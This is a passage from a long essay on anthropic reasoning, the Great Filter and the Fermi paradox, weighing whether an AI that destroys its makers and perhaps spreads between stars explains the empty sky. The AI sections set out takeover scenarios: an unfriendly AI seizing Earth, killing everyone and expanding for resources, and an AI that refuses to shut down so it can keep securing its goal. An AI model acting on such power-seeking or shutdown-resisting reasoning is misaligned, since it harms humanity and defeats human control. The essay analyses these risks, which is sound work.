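*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the EA Forum, argued against making this correction. The most thorough criticism is *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* by the philosopher Thomas (2024), who thinks the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but argues that it leaves out half the evidence, because surviving for a long time is itself a reason to think eruptions are rare.

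Suppose humanity has lasted for 22 periods and geologists find two eruptions, a rate of one in 11. Suppose also that the true chance per period is either one in 11 or one in two. Given that humanity survived, finding only two eruptions is about 15 times as probable if the true chance is one in two. But surviving all 22 periods was about 79,000 times as probable if the true chance is one in 11. Taken together, the evidence favours one in 11 by about 5,000 to 1, so the observed rate was a good guide to the true chance. Someone who considered only the first comparison would wrongly conclude that the record badly understates the danger. Thomas compares this mistake to reading a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

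Ćirković and colleagues could reply that someone who exists only because Earth survived should not count its survival as evidence. Thomas answers by imagining Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything Jill knows about Earth's history. The only difference is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why this should affect anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

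Thomas applies the same reasoning to Tegmark and Bostrom's model. If we use all the evidence in it, including the fact that nothing has destroyed our region in 13.7 billion years, Earth's formation date adds no information. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the rate of catastrophes then changes from one every 2.5 billion years to one every 4.5 billion, the same limit we would get by treating survival as an ordinary trial.

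Thomas seems right about a single planet that we can identify independently of whether anyone survives there. The case is less clear in a universe with a vast number of planets. In one of Thomas's own examples, a researcher looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. The fact that none of them died of a heart attack before 100 is little evidence that the diet is healthy. It would be good evidence if the researcher had chosen ten people on the diet when they were young and all of them had reached 100. In a large enough universe, a few planets will survive however great the danger. Under SIA, we treat the Earth like a person chosen when young, whereas under SSA with only survivors in the reference class, we treat it like a centenarian found by searching for one.

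Thomas would rather not settle this by choosing a rule. Normally, we should match our beliefs to the chances we know, and it would be odd if our ordinary reasoning about a coin toss depended on how many people would come to exist because of how the coin landed.

### Why the Great Filter might lie ahead

SIA strengthens the case that q is small, but it also makes our own future look worse. In *SIA doomsday* (2010), Katja Grace applied it to the Great Filter and concluded that much of the filter probably lies ahead of us.

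Suppose two possible worlds each have 1,000 planets. In the early-filter world, only one planet produces a civilisation at our stage, and it is certain to spread through space. In the late-filter world, all 1,000 planets produce such a civilisation, but each has only a one-in-1,000 chance of spreading. Either world produces one spreading civilisation on average. If we begin with even odds between the two worlds, our own chance of spreading is about 50 per cent. But the late-filter world contains 1,000 times as many civilisations at our stage. Under SIA, it is therefore 1,000 times as probable as the early-filter world, and our chance of spreading falls to about 0.2 per cent.

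*Very Bad News*, a post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias, illustrates the argument with three small worlds. Together they had five planets at our stage, three of them in the world with a late filter. Hanson already accepted SIA, partly because it blocks the ordinary doomsday argument, and in the post he "drastically" raised his estimate of the risk to humanity.

*SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* discusses how SIA can block one doomsday argument and yet produce another. In the coin example, ten people wake up in the first ten rooms whether the coin lands heads or tails, so once we know that we are one of them, SIA gives us no reason to prefer either outcome. Grace's worlds, by contrast, differ in how many civilisations reach our stage.

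*[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raises the objection that we know enough about our planet to distinguish it from any other within a reasonable distance, so it shouldn't matter how many other planets have people on them. The post's author later withdrew it. An early filter that leaves life on only one planet in four would have given the Earth a one-in-four chance of having people, while a late filter that leaves life on all four makes our existence certain. Our existence therefore still favours the late filter by four to one.

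*SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the filter depend on timing. If most civilisations reached our stage only recently, none would have had time to become visible, and the empty sky would not mean that they were going to fail. The objection is sound, but it requires nearly all civilisations to have reached this stage at about the same time, and most rocky planets in the Milky Way are billions of years older than the Earth.

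Grace examined other rules in a thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*. One is full non-indexical conditioning, under which we favour hypotheses that make it more probable that somebody with exactly our memories exists. Like SIA, it reliably increased the estimated risk of extinction. SSA usually did too, but not for every choice of parameters. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace summed this up by saying that the three rules "basically agree".

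#### How q can fall while L rises

Suppose we have had 1,000 neighbours and start with three possibilities. There is a 10 per cent chance that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves before they can build anything that spreads. The other two possibilities each have a 45 per cent chance. In both, civilisations usually survive, but in one q is 0.01 and in the other spreading catastrophes are impossible.

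If we count our survival as evidence, the undamaged Earth nearly rules out q = 0.01. The probability that damage can't spread rises from 45 to 82 per cent, and the probability that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves from 10 to 18 per cent. The same evidence therefore lowers our estimate of q and raises our estimate of L. This matters more under SIA, because we should then expect that there have been many neighbours.

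### Expanding civilisations under each rule

Olson's *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) repeats his earlier calculation using SIA instead of SSA. If civilisations expand at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the probability that we could see at least one is 1 − v³, and the average number in view is 1/v³ − 1. The SSA figures below come from the version of his earlier model in which our date is average.

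| Speed of expansion | Chance of seeing none under SSA | Chance of seeing none under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the speed of light | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 79% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 73% |

The empty sky is therefore more surprising under SIA. But even if a perfect search found nobody, by Olson's formula we should still expect civilisations to occupy about 95 per cent of the universe eventually, if they can expand at half the speed of light. His main results don't depend on the details of cosmology or of how life evolves. Olson takes this as a reason for suspicion, and calls SIA the weakest link in the argument.

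Olson and Ord used the same approach to ask about our own future. Let γ be the rate at which civilisations reach our stage in empty space, and let *x* be the chance that one of them goes on to expand between galaxies. The number of civilisations that find themselves in our situation is proportional to

γ × e^(−γxv³s)

where *s* is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The exponential is the fraction of space that nobody has yet taken. Since we know almost nothing about γ, Olson and Ord give equal weight to every power of ten over a very wide range. When we add up the observers over all these possible rates, we are left with a factor of 1/(xv³).

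Under SIA, we should therefore divide our original probability for each value of x by x, and our probability for each speed v by v³, then rescale. If we began with even odds that x was one in ten or one in 1,000, we would become 99 per cent sure that it was one in 1,000. If we began with even odds that the greatest practical speed was 10 or 90 per cent of the speed of light, we would become 99.9 per cent sure of the lower speed. Slow or rare expansion leaves more empty space, so more civilisations like ours can arise in it.

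A perfect search that found no expanding civilisations would cancel the shift towards low speeds, because slow expansion should have left many civilisations in view. Only succeeding in expanding ourselves would cancel the shift towards a low x, and by then the information would be of no use to us.

Since this kind of expansion counts as a spreading catastrophe, a low x suggests a low q. But x is also low if civilisations die before they expand. Olson and Ord point out that x is the product of the chances of surviving each danger and then deciding to expand, and that the same division applies to every factor. As long as the dangers are independent and every civilisation faces them, we can't attribute all the pessimism to civilisations that choose not to expand. Their model also predicts that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to the stars at a fifth of the speed of light,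 should run into unexpected difficulties. If much faster spacecraft turn out to be practical, we should also trust the gloomy estimate of our survival less.

In 2022, Tristan Cook compared the rules using a version of the grabby model and three sets of assumptions about how easily civilisations arise. Under SIA, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe was below 0.1 per cent for all three. Under SSA, with a reference class of all civilisations at our stage, it was between 68 and 95 per cent. People who agree about the biology and the astronomy could therefore still disagree about whether we are alone because they use different rules.

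Cook also found that Hanson and colleagues used reference classes inconsistently. They inferred several hard steps by comparing the Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long. But they called our date early by comparing it with the dates of civilisations on all planets, including those that might stay habitable for trillions of years. If we used the wider class throughout and thought that these long-lived planets could support advanced life, we would infer few hard steps, and our date would need much less explanation.

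### Simulated observers

Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, argues that Grace's conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that people in our situation exist only on planets with young civilisations. A civilisation that had expanded through space might run computer simulations of people like us, and the simulated people could vastly outnumber the people on all the planets where civilisations end early.

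For example, suppose an expanding civilisation simulates a trillion times as many observers like us in each galaxy as Grace's doomed civilisations would contain. Under SIA, a world with expansion and simulations is then a trillion times as probable as a world where every civilisation fails. Even if the chance that simulated people would be conscious were only one in a million, the world with simulations would still be a million times as probable. Xu concludes that someone who accepts SIA should expect to be living in a simulation, and has no strong reason to think that the filter lies ahead of civilisations outside the simulation.

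The possibility that we are in a simulation undercuts Grace's argument but is not very reassuring. Simulating a civilisation that fills a galaxy would presumably take far more resources than simulating one that is just beginning, so most simulations of people like us might end early. In a simulation, the empty sky would also be poor evidence about what technology can do, because the builders might have left other civilisations out. If we assume that we are not in a simulation, we no longer count simulated people in the comparison, and Grace's conclusion holds again.

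Xu and Shulman do not endorse SIA and prefer an approach closer to Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, in which we ask what everyone in our situation should do rather than how probable each world is. The answer depends on what we value. In Cook's model, people who want the greatest total welfare should act as if there will be many expanding civilisations, while those who care about average welfare should act as if there will probably be no others.

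### What we can conclude without either rule

Someone who rejects both SSA and SIA can follow Thomas and treat survival as an ordinary trial. The earlier limit on Nq then holds, but limiting q requires a separate estimate of N.

A more cautious reader could ignore the fact that we have survived and use only what we see in the sky. For slow, conspicuous fronts, this discards almost no evidence, because nearly all of the evidence comes from the empty sky. For fronts that travel almost as fast as light, it leaves very little evidence, except about dangers that we can test against natural events.

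Rejecting the rules doesn't give us a reassuring estimate of L either. Thomas argues that we can treat our species' survival for roughly 200,000 years as ordinary evidence that natural extinctions are rare. But nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 of those years. By the rule of three, surviving 80 years rules out only a nuclear extinction risk above about 4 per cent a year.

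## Artificial intelligence as the disputed case

Nuclear weapons might destroy the civilisation that builds them but would not harm its neighbours, whereas an artificial intelligence might destroy its makers and then spread to other stars. Many people who worry about AI expect it to do both, so the empty sky is relevant to their fears in a way that it isn't to fears of nuclear war. Since 2010 they and their critics have argued about how reassuring it is.

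In the usual version of this fear, an AI becomes able to improve its own design and soon surpasses people at everything, which writers on the subject call an *intelligence explosion*. Its goals differ from ours. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, so the AI takes over the Earth, kills everybody in the process and goes on to other stars for more. Writers in this debate call such a machine an *unfriendly AI*, and it causes a spreading catastrophe.

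### Why an expanding AI can't explain the silence

Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, measured the Great Filter in powers of ten. We can see more than 10²⁰ stars that are billions of years old but no interstellar civilisation from any of them, so the chance that a given star produces one is probably no more than about 1 in 10²⁰. That makes the filter at least 20 powers of ten. If just a tenth of it, or two powers of ten, lies ahead of us, our chance of spreading through space is below 1 per cent.

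Katja Grace asked the same month whether AI could be what stops us, and argued in *SIA says AI is no big threat* that an AI that expanded through space would mean that a star had got through the whole filter. If another civilisation in our past light cone had set off such an AI, the AI would already have rebuilt our part of the universe. So if we are going to set one off, all of the filter must lie behind us.

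Grace then used the silence as evidence that we won't produce an expanding AI. A deep filter makes large obstacles more likely both behind us and ahead of us. An expanding AI in our future would require the obstacles ahead to be tiny, so the silence makes it less probable. The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes it much less probable still, because it gives more weight to worlds with many civilisations at our stage. If every such civilisation soon produced an expanding AI, we would have to be the only one in our region.

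Under SSA, the answer depends on whether AIs belong in the reference class. If they do, an intelligence explosion would presumably create so many of them that we would be strangely early, so we should strongly doubt that one will happen. If they don't, the doomsday argument implies that we should strongly expect an intelligence explosion.

Grace's conclusion covers only an AI that expands. The same reasoning makes obstacles ahead of us more likely, and an AI that killed everybody and did not expand would be one of them. In a remark that a commenter later quoted under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, Hanson said that people who fear for humanity mainly because of the Great Filter should worry most about an "unambitious" AI, one with no use for the rest of the universe. He suggested that designers should perhaps start with ambition, since it seems much easier to make an AI ambitious than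 friendly.

The argument doesn't strictly need SIA, but is far weaker without it. Another commenter in that thread said it would be surprising to learn that fewer than one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ produces intelligent life, but much more surprising to learn that fewer than one civilisation in 10¹⁰⁰ avoids destroying itself. Anyone who agrees will attribute most of a deep filter to the steps behind us and learn little about what lies ahead.

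### From the filter to the risk

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* appeared in 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site used by many of the people most worried about AI. Gregory Lewis (2015) later put the same text on his own website as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the great filter*, so he presumably wrote it. It started from Hanson's parenthetical remark that the disaster ahead of us can't be an unfriendly AI "because that should be visible". Lewis went further and concluded that the silence should substantially reduce how much of the risk to humanity we attribute to AI. Elsewhere on LessWrong, one commenter called this among the best arguments against worrying about an AI that consumes everything.

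Whether the conclusion follows depends on what civilisations do if AI doesn't kill them. Suppose we know that one civilisation in ten destroys itself soon after reaching our stage, but we don't know how. We think three causes are equally likely: an AI that then expands beyond its planet, an AI that stays there, or something else confined to the planet, such as a war. As in the earlier examples, we also give even odds to having had no neighbours or 1,000, and treat our survival as an ordinary trial.

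| What destroys one civilisation in ten | Before considering the silence | After, if survivors never expand | After, if half the survivors expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that then expands | 33% | 20% | 33% |
| An AI that stays at home | 33% | 40% | 33% |
| Something else that stays at home | 33% | 40% | 33% |

If survivors never expand, the silence rules out only the combination of 1,000 neighbours with expanding AIs, and AI's total share of the risk falls from 67 to 60 per cent. But if half the survivors expand, 1,000 neighbours would have filled the sky whatever killed the rest. We can then infer from the silence that we had no neighbours, but not which danger is the greatest.

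So Lewis's conclusion holds only if AIs that kill their makers spread and civilisations that keep control of their AIs stay at home. There is little reason to expect this difference. A civilisation with a friendly AI would also want more energy and material, and it might expand as fast as it could to get ahead of any hostile AI. If moral concerns slowed it from 99.9999 to 99.999 per cent of the speed of light, people on the far side of the galaxy would have about a year's warning instead of five weeks.

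Some people on LessWrong have suggested that civilisations that keep control of their AI might leave other stars alone more often than AIs that escape control. Evolution sometimes produces creatures that value restraint or respect their neighbours' territory, whereas a goal that somebody programmed by mistake would rarely include either. If they are right, the silence is slightly better news about our chances of controlling AI. But this difference would explain the silence only if practically every civilisation both kept control and chose restraint, which is hard to believe.

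Someone who is sure that there were 1,000 neighbouring civilisations can draw a firmer conclusion. By the rule of three, no more than about 0.3 per cent of civilisations at our stage go on to expand, whether or not an AI is in charge. An expanding AI would then be unlikely to destroy humanity, but humanity would be just as unlikely to spread to the stars, and something else would have to be stopping nearly all civilisations from expanding.

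### A small filter can be a large risk

Lewis's post gives a good example of how a danger can be serious without being the Great Filter. In its example, a planet has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a 1 in 10 chance of getting through an intelligence explosion safely. If the AIs don't expand beyond their home, AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the filter on Hanson's scale, which counts powers of ten (1 out of 101), even though it destroys nine civilisations out of ten. If the AIs do expand, they pass through the filter themselves, so AI accounts for none of it.

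There are at least 10²² stars in our past light cone. If only one star in 10²⁴ produces a technological civilisation, the expected number of others is 0.01. If it is also true that only AIs that escape human-like control expand, we couldn't tell from the silence whether the risk is low or high. The same could hold with less extreme numbers.

If one civilisation in ten loses control, the expected number of expanding AIs is 0.001, and the chance that we see none is 99.9 per cent. If nine in ten lose control, the expected number is 0.009, and the chance that we see none is 99.1 per cent. Because a ninefold increase in risk lowers that chance by less than one percentage point, someone who began by thinking the two levels of risk equally likely should still think them about equally likely.

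A technology that destroyed 99 per cent of the civilisations that developed it would account for only two of Hanson's 20 powers of ten. To account for ten of them, it would have to destroy all but one civilisation in ten billion. Showing that AI is not the Great Filter would therefore rule out only a near-total rate of destruction, and AI could still destroy most of the civilisations that develop it.

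Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the danger from AI, responded similarly to the 2012 post. He wrote that people at the institute had always thought unfriendly AI made the Great Filter harder to explain, and had never offered AI as the explanation. He suspected, and hoped, that "a hidden rarity factor", some early step, makes civilisations far rarer than they appear. He also mentioned that an older species' AI might police our region and let newcomers get as far as we have but no further, though he wasn't sure what we should do if that were true.

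Yudkowsky thought some critics wrongly assumed that people who feared AI must accept an argument because it would make AI look more threatening, then counted the argument's failure against them. Another participant asked whether anyone had seriously proposed that unfriendly AI explains the silence. That explanation would replace the unlikely idea that all biological civilisations decline to colonise the galaxy with the equally unlikely idea that all robotic ones do. Readers found an article by George Dvorsky, the journalist whose list of disasters Sandberg later answered, and a list of possible explanations on Wikipedia, but nobody could name a serious advocate.

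#### Armstrong's dilemma

In August 2014 Stuart Armstrong, who had worked out with Sandberg how to send probes to millions of galaxies, argued that either the filter is early or AI is hard. He reasoned that an advanced AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must act before anyone builds one. If AI is easy to build, we are already close to doing so, and the filter must be mostly behind us.

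Readers proposed a third possibility, that species tend to die when they are about to build such an AI. This explanation requires some lethal technology to come just before AI in almost every civilisation, but different civilisations would presumably discover things in different orders.

A better objection was to the word "easily". If the filter exists, then something we would have called surprising is true, so we can't dismiss remote possibilities as quickly as we normally would. We may have misunderstood astrophysics, or perhaps no machine can survive the journey between stars. One reader pointed out that nothing we know of has copied itself away from Earth's rich supply of energy and materials. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations make it likely that interstellar travel is possible, but they don't settle whether anybody can build the machines.

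If Armstrong is right, the dilemma should not comfort us. Someone who learns that AI is easy to build should conclude that the filter is early and that we have probably had no neighbours. In that case, we can learn nothing from the silence about how dangerous AI is.

### Whether we would see it coming

The argument that an unfriendly AI "should be visible" holds only if we would have time to see it. Several readers of the 2012 post denied that we would. An AI travelling from the far side of the galaxy at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would give us only about a century's warning. One reader estimated that a civilisation becomes detectable less than 200 years before its intelligence explosion. An empty sky would therefore be almost no evidence against fast AIs. The title of Scott Aaronson's blog post about Hanson's later model, *Once we can see them, it’s too late*, summarises this point.

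Another reader replied that this explains too little. If civilisations were common and their AIs spread this fast, the AIs would have taken most of the suitable planets long ago, so few new civilisations would arise as late as ours. Nearly all the civilisations that saw an empty sky would have arisen much earlier. We should then be surprised to exist this late, whether we consider the number of observers like us or their share of all observers.

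The defender of fast AIs answered that we already know when we live, and that a young civilisation living at this time should expect to see an empty sky even if AIs have taken most of the universe.

Both are right, because they are discussing different parts of the evidence. Faster expansion makes the empty sky less surprising but our survival more surprising. Assuming that the AIs expanded faster therefore doesn't resolve the difficulty for someone who wants to believe both that neighbours were common and that their AIs usually expanded. That person has to deny that our survival is evidence, and Thomas and the defenders of SIA dispute that step.

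The same reader pointed out that a particle at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light has only about 22 times its energy at rest, while accelerators already reach thousands of times. Stopping a machine intact at the other end is a much harder engineering problem. Somebody suggested using a planet's magnetic field, but a steady magnetic field pushes a moving charge sideways and takes no energy from it, so the machine would turn without slowing down. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the speed of the fastest probe that Armstrong and Sandberg designed, the warning from the far side of the galaxy would be about 1,000 years.

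#### A first civilisation that destroys everything

In July 2023 Jadon Schmitt asked readers of the EA Forum why no power-seeking AI from elsewhere in the universe had destroyed us. Two months earlier, *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* had offered an answer that would be terrible news if true. The post reversed an argument from Yudkowsky, who had said he doubted that a superintelligent AI could travel faster than light, partly because we would then expect one to have reached us.

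Suppose an AI can travel faster than light, and the first civilisation anywhere always builds one that kills everybody. The AI then takes over the entire universe before a second civilisation can appear. Since nobody lives after that, everyone who asks about aliens belongs to the first civilisation, or one extremely close to it, and sees an empty sky. On this theory, we should expect to see no aliens shortly before we destroy everything.

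The theory fails if the AIs travel slower than light, because light from the first civilisation's disaster would reach some places before the AI did, and civilisations would continue to arise in regions it hadn't reached. The post lists the lack of any known way to travel faster than light as the first hole in its argument. It also says that exponential growth might not fill a large enough universe, and that a huge universe would need an implausibly strong early filter for us to be the first this late.

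That last difficulty seems to remove most of the theory's appeal, because an early filter strong enough to keep everyone else from appearing for nearly 14 billion years would already explain the silence without any AI. One commenter came to a similar conclusion and thought the most likely filter was the evolution of complex cells. The post does show, though, that a theory under which AI always kills everybody can predict an empty sky as strongly as one under which AI is harmless.

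### An AI that dies with its makers

AI can be a filter if it destroys its makers and never expands. This idea had no advocates in 2012 but gained some in the 2020s. Bailey raised the possibility in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023), a paper addressed to the intelligence services. The astrophysicist Michael Garrett developed it the following year in *Acta Astronautica* and summarised his paper in *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* (The Conversation, 2024).

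Garrett thinks that AI may improve much faster than a civilisation can learn to control it or settle other planets. In this scenario, governments hand more and more military decisions to competing AI systems to gain an advantage. A rapid escalation could then destroy the whole civilisation, including the AIs. Because they are all on one planet, no machine survives to spread.

Garrett estimates from our own case that a technological civilisation might typically last less than 100 years. We became able to send and receive signals between the stars in about 1960, and Garrett expects superintelligence in about 2040. With this lifetime, optimistic versions of the Drake equation give only a handful of civilisations in the galaxy at any time, which would explain why nobody has heard from them.

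It does less to explain why nobody has arrived. If "a handful" means five civilisations, each lasting 100 years, a new one would have to arise every 20 years to keep the number at five. At that rate, the galaxy would have produced 500 million in ten billion years. For the absence of any expansion to be reasonably likely, each civilisation's chance of expanding, whether by surviving or by leaving behind an AI that outlived it, could be no more than about three in 500 million.

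War seems unlikely to be this reliable, since a few AIs could easily outlast the fighting, or one side could win. Garrett could reduce the number of civilisations by supposing that life begins less often, but then the early steps would explain more of the absence of visible civilisations and AI would explain less. The scenario is a plausible way for one civilisation to end, including ours, whether or not it explains why we see no others.

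It also has different implications for our safety than the usual fear about AI. Garrett recommends settling other planets as soon as possible, along with stronger regulation. Those settlements might survive a war on Earth, but they would offer little protection from an AI that would dismantle them for material.

#### Could an AI simply have modest goals?

An AI could also outlive its makers and never leave its home system because its goals required nothing further away. A commenter on the 2012 post imagined an AI instructed to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It stimulates the pleasure centres of everybody's brain, then works out how to blow up the Sun so that its task is complete and it can shut down.

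One reply was that an AI trying to maximise its chance of success would not shut down. It would send probes to make sure the Sun stayed destroyed, in case the explosion had failed or aliens tried to repair it. Designers would probably have to give an AI a specific reason not to seek more energy and equipment. An AI with a small, achievable goal might stop, and some mistakes in trying to build a safe AI could produce such an AI. But these mistakes could act as a late filter only if practically every civilisation made the same kind.

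### The argument in 2025 and 2026

In *Losing the Future*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still expect an AI that expands. They worry that in 10,000 years every star within 10,000 light years of Earth might be inside a Dyson sphere, with nobody there to enjoy the energy. That implies expansion at nearly the speed of light. Even so, they write, no disaster on Earth could reach more than a few billion galaxies.

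They attribute the absence of other such disasters to distance. The story in their book ends with an AI that might meet aliens hundreds of millions of years from now, and in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they refer readers to the grabby aliens model by Hanson and colleagues. Their position is consistent with that absence, provided civilisations are as rare as they are in the model.

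Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that the AI would probably not be conscious. If they are right, and unconscious machines don't count as observers, an intelligence explosion would not make us unusually early, so Grace's argument from SSA would give no reason to doubt that one is coming.

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a recent LessWrong post, applies the old reassurance to AI. It argues that if AI keeps improving along its present trend, it should eventually do something visible from other stars. Humanity is probably not special, so the same should have happened in countless other places, yet astronomers see nothing. The post rejects the explanation that fast-moving AIs are invisible until they arrive, because one that started anywhere in our local group of galaxies before roughly the last 0.1 per cent of the universe's history would already have reached us. It therefore predicts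 that the trend will stop before AI becomes powerful enough to be visible across space.

A reader objected that this uses the silence selectively. The post assumes that we are not alone, then treats the absence of alien AIs as evidence about AI. The reader replied that there is also no sign of any civilisation that survived its AI, and that the simplest explanation for both absences is that we are alone. To show how little the post's argument proves, the reader constructed an opposite one, in which many civilisations must have arisen and some must have wanted to expand. Since none arrived, something must have killed them, and because it might have been AI, we should be *more* afraid of AI than if clouds had always hidden the stars. The reader thought this argument was just as unsound as the original, because an AI that killed its makers would probably have expanded too.

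Others doubted that we know what to look for. One compared us to squirrels who expect a superintelligence to hoard nuts on an astronomical scale. The same commenter added that the best catalogue of individual stars covers only about 1 per cent of the Milky Way's stars. The author replied that Dyson spheres would still give off waste heat.

Even if we accept the post's claims about alien neighbours and telescopes, a limit on visible growth would not protect us. According to the post, humanity's energy use has grown by seven powers of ten and would have to grow by another 13 to equal the output of a star. The author guesses that progress will stop after five to seven of those 13. The author also thinks an AI is unlikely to kill us and then stop before becoming visible, because the range between the two is narrow. But by the post's own figures, that range could be as wide as 13 powers of ten,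 nearly twice the seven so far. An AI could kill everyone on Earth without any of this growth, since a war or an engineered disease could do that with the energy people already use.

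## Whether a planet without neighbours can still harm more than itself

If the silence means that we have no neighbours, our technology has nobody else to hurt at present. This seems an easier way to conclude that it endangers only us, but it depends on who lives within range, whereas the original inference was about how far the damage can travel. Having no neighbours would not shorten that distance, and somebody may come within range later, just as somebody may later cross an empty field with a landmine in it.

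A planet without neighbours may still have life nearby. N counts only technological civilisations, and planets with microbes or animals could be common in the Milky Way without our having noticed any. A front that consumed planets would kill whatever lived on them and prevent anything else from evolving there. Most of the Earth-like planets that will ever exist have probably not formed yet, and vacuum decay would prevent them from forming wherever it spread. Philosophers disagree about whether you can harm someone by preventing them from existing, but technology that did this would affect far more than the planet it came from.

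A local catastrophe leaves the rest of the universe open to others. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* points out that if humanity died out, another species from Earth or a civilisation from elsewhere might still settle space. A spreading catastrophe could destroy these successors too.

There may also be civilisations that we can't see yet. N depends on our past light cone, but a front from Earth would move into the future. We see a galaxy a billion light years away as it was about a billion years ago, and even a front travelling almost at the speed of light would take another billion years to get there. A civilisation could arise there at any time in those two billion years without our knowing. So even if nobody has ever been near enough to harm us, we may still be able to harm others.

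Finally, we might put the victims there ourselves. If people settled other stars, a disaster that began in one settlement could destroy the rest.

### How far the damage could reach

The expansion of the universe limits how far a planet's effects could reach. Because the expansion is speeding up, a signal sent today will never reach most of the galaxies we can see. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls the region we can still influence the *affectable universe*. It is a sphere around us with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, measured by where the galaxies are now. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe.

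Anything slower than light reaches proportionally less far, and the number of galaxies falls with the cube of the distance.

| Average speed of the front | Greatest reach, in light years | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of light | 16.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 50% | 8.3 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 10% | 1.7 billion | 20 million |
| 2% | 330 million | 160,000 |

Probes would have to keep accelerating to reach these distances, because the expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts. An object leaving the Earth's part of the Milky Way at less than about 0.2 per cent of the speed of light would not escape the galaxy's gravity. A slow-spreading catastrophe might therefore be confined to one galaxy, but it could still reach some 100 billion stars.

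About three more galaxies pass out of reach each year, and in roughly 150 billion years nothing will be able to leave the Local Group, the 55 galaxies bound together by gravity that include our own. Ord notes that a disaster in one such group could then no longer spread to another.

Even if our galaxy is empty, we can't be sure that we could never affect anyone. A civilisation that exists today up to 33 billion light years away could send settlers into regions that our front would also reach. Ord calculates that, if we allow for civilisations that set out earlier, we would have to be alone within 79.4 billion light years, a sphere with about five times the volume of the observable universe.

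These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density, which is now in some doubt. When combined with other data, results from DESI, a survey of more than 20 million galaxies, provide evidence that dark energy varies. According to *ΛCDM* (2025), this evidence has a strength of between three and four standard deviations. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another large galaxy survey don't quite fit ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, either.

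If dark energy faded enough that the universe's expansion stopped accelerating for good, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a front could reach. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, also mentions a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse, which would end the front.

### A danger that grows with every settlement

In the June 2025 post that started the exchange with Joseph_Chu, JordanStone argued that settling other stars would eventually increase the risk of extinction, although people often recommend settling other planets as insurance against it. The post uses the term "galactic x-risk" (existential risk) for an event that could ruin a civilisation of any size. A civilisation spread over many stars would consist of many independent groups, any one of which could start such an event. JordanStone thought the most likely motive would be a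 wish to end suffering on an enormous scale, but an accident would be just as destructive.

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at running a settlement for a century starts a spreading catastrophe, and let *M* be the number of independent attempts. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^M

This is one minus the probability of silence from N neighbours, with our own settlements in place of the neighbours. If p is one in a million and there are a million settlements, the chance of a catastrophe is 63 per cent in one century and more than 99 per cent over five.

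Toby Ord responded to this argument with a toy model in which each planet also has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying only itself. The first few settlements greatly reduce the risk of losing everything, because survivors on one planet can resettle another. With two planets, that risk falls from about 10 per cent per century to 1 per cent. It is lowest with about six planets, at seven in a million, and then rises because each new planet adds more danger than protection. Ord had already considered how settlements might agree not to attack one another, but hadn't noticed that the risk of accidents would multiply even if they all cooperated. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent per century with 100 billion settled systems, each system's risk would have to be about one in ten trillion.

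JordanStone also claimed that "if aliens exist, there is no long-term future". Aliens would add to M, and we would have no control over their p. A vacuum bubble they set off might already be on its way. JordanStone accepts that advanced civilisations might coordinate or deter one another, but considers the risk very high if they develop independently.

This claim partly undermines itself. If it is true, the Earth's survival suggests that no aliens have emerged, as JordanStone told Chu. The argument then supports a warning about our own descendants much better than one about aliens.

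The first post gave estimates for ten possible catastrophes, including self-replicating machines, vacuum decay, superintelligent AI and hostile aliens. Treating them as independent gives a probability of more than 99 per cent that at least one is real and could destroy a galactic civilisation, but they clearly aren't independent, since the AI and the aliens would use the other items on the list as weapons. In the comments, JordanStone explained that "probably" in the title meant only a little over 50 per cent.

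JordanStone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, put the probability at 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day". The name "vulnerable universe" came from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. This sequel traces the danger to three features of the groups that might settle space: they are powerful, they want different things, and there are many of them. Removing any one of these features would greatly reduce the risk. Settlers could, for instance, limit how much energy anyone controls, or send out machines to gather resources while people stayed at home.

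### Whether defenders could win

The first post assumed that weapons would always beat defences in the end. Lukas Finnveden, a commenter, thought the opposite was more likely. To destroy something very far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a small target, and the target can avoid it by moving unpredictably. An attacker ten light years away sees the target as it was ten years ago, and a laser beam takes another ten years to arrive, so the attacker has to predict the target's position twenty years ahead. This would protect ships and space stations much better than planets, which can't dodge.

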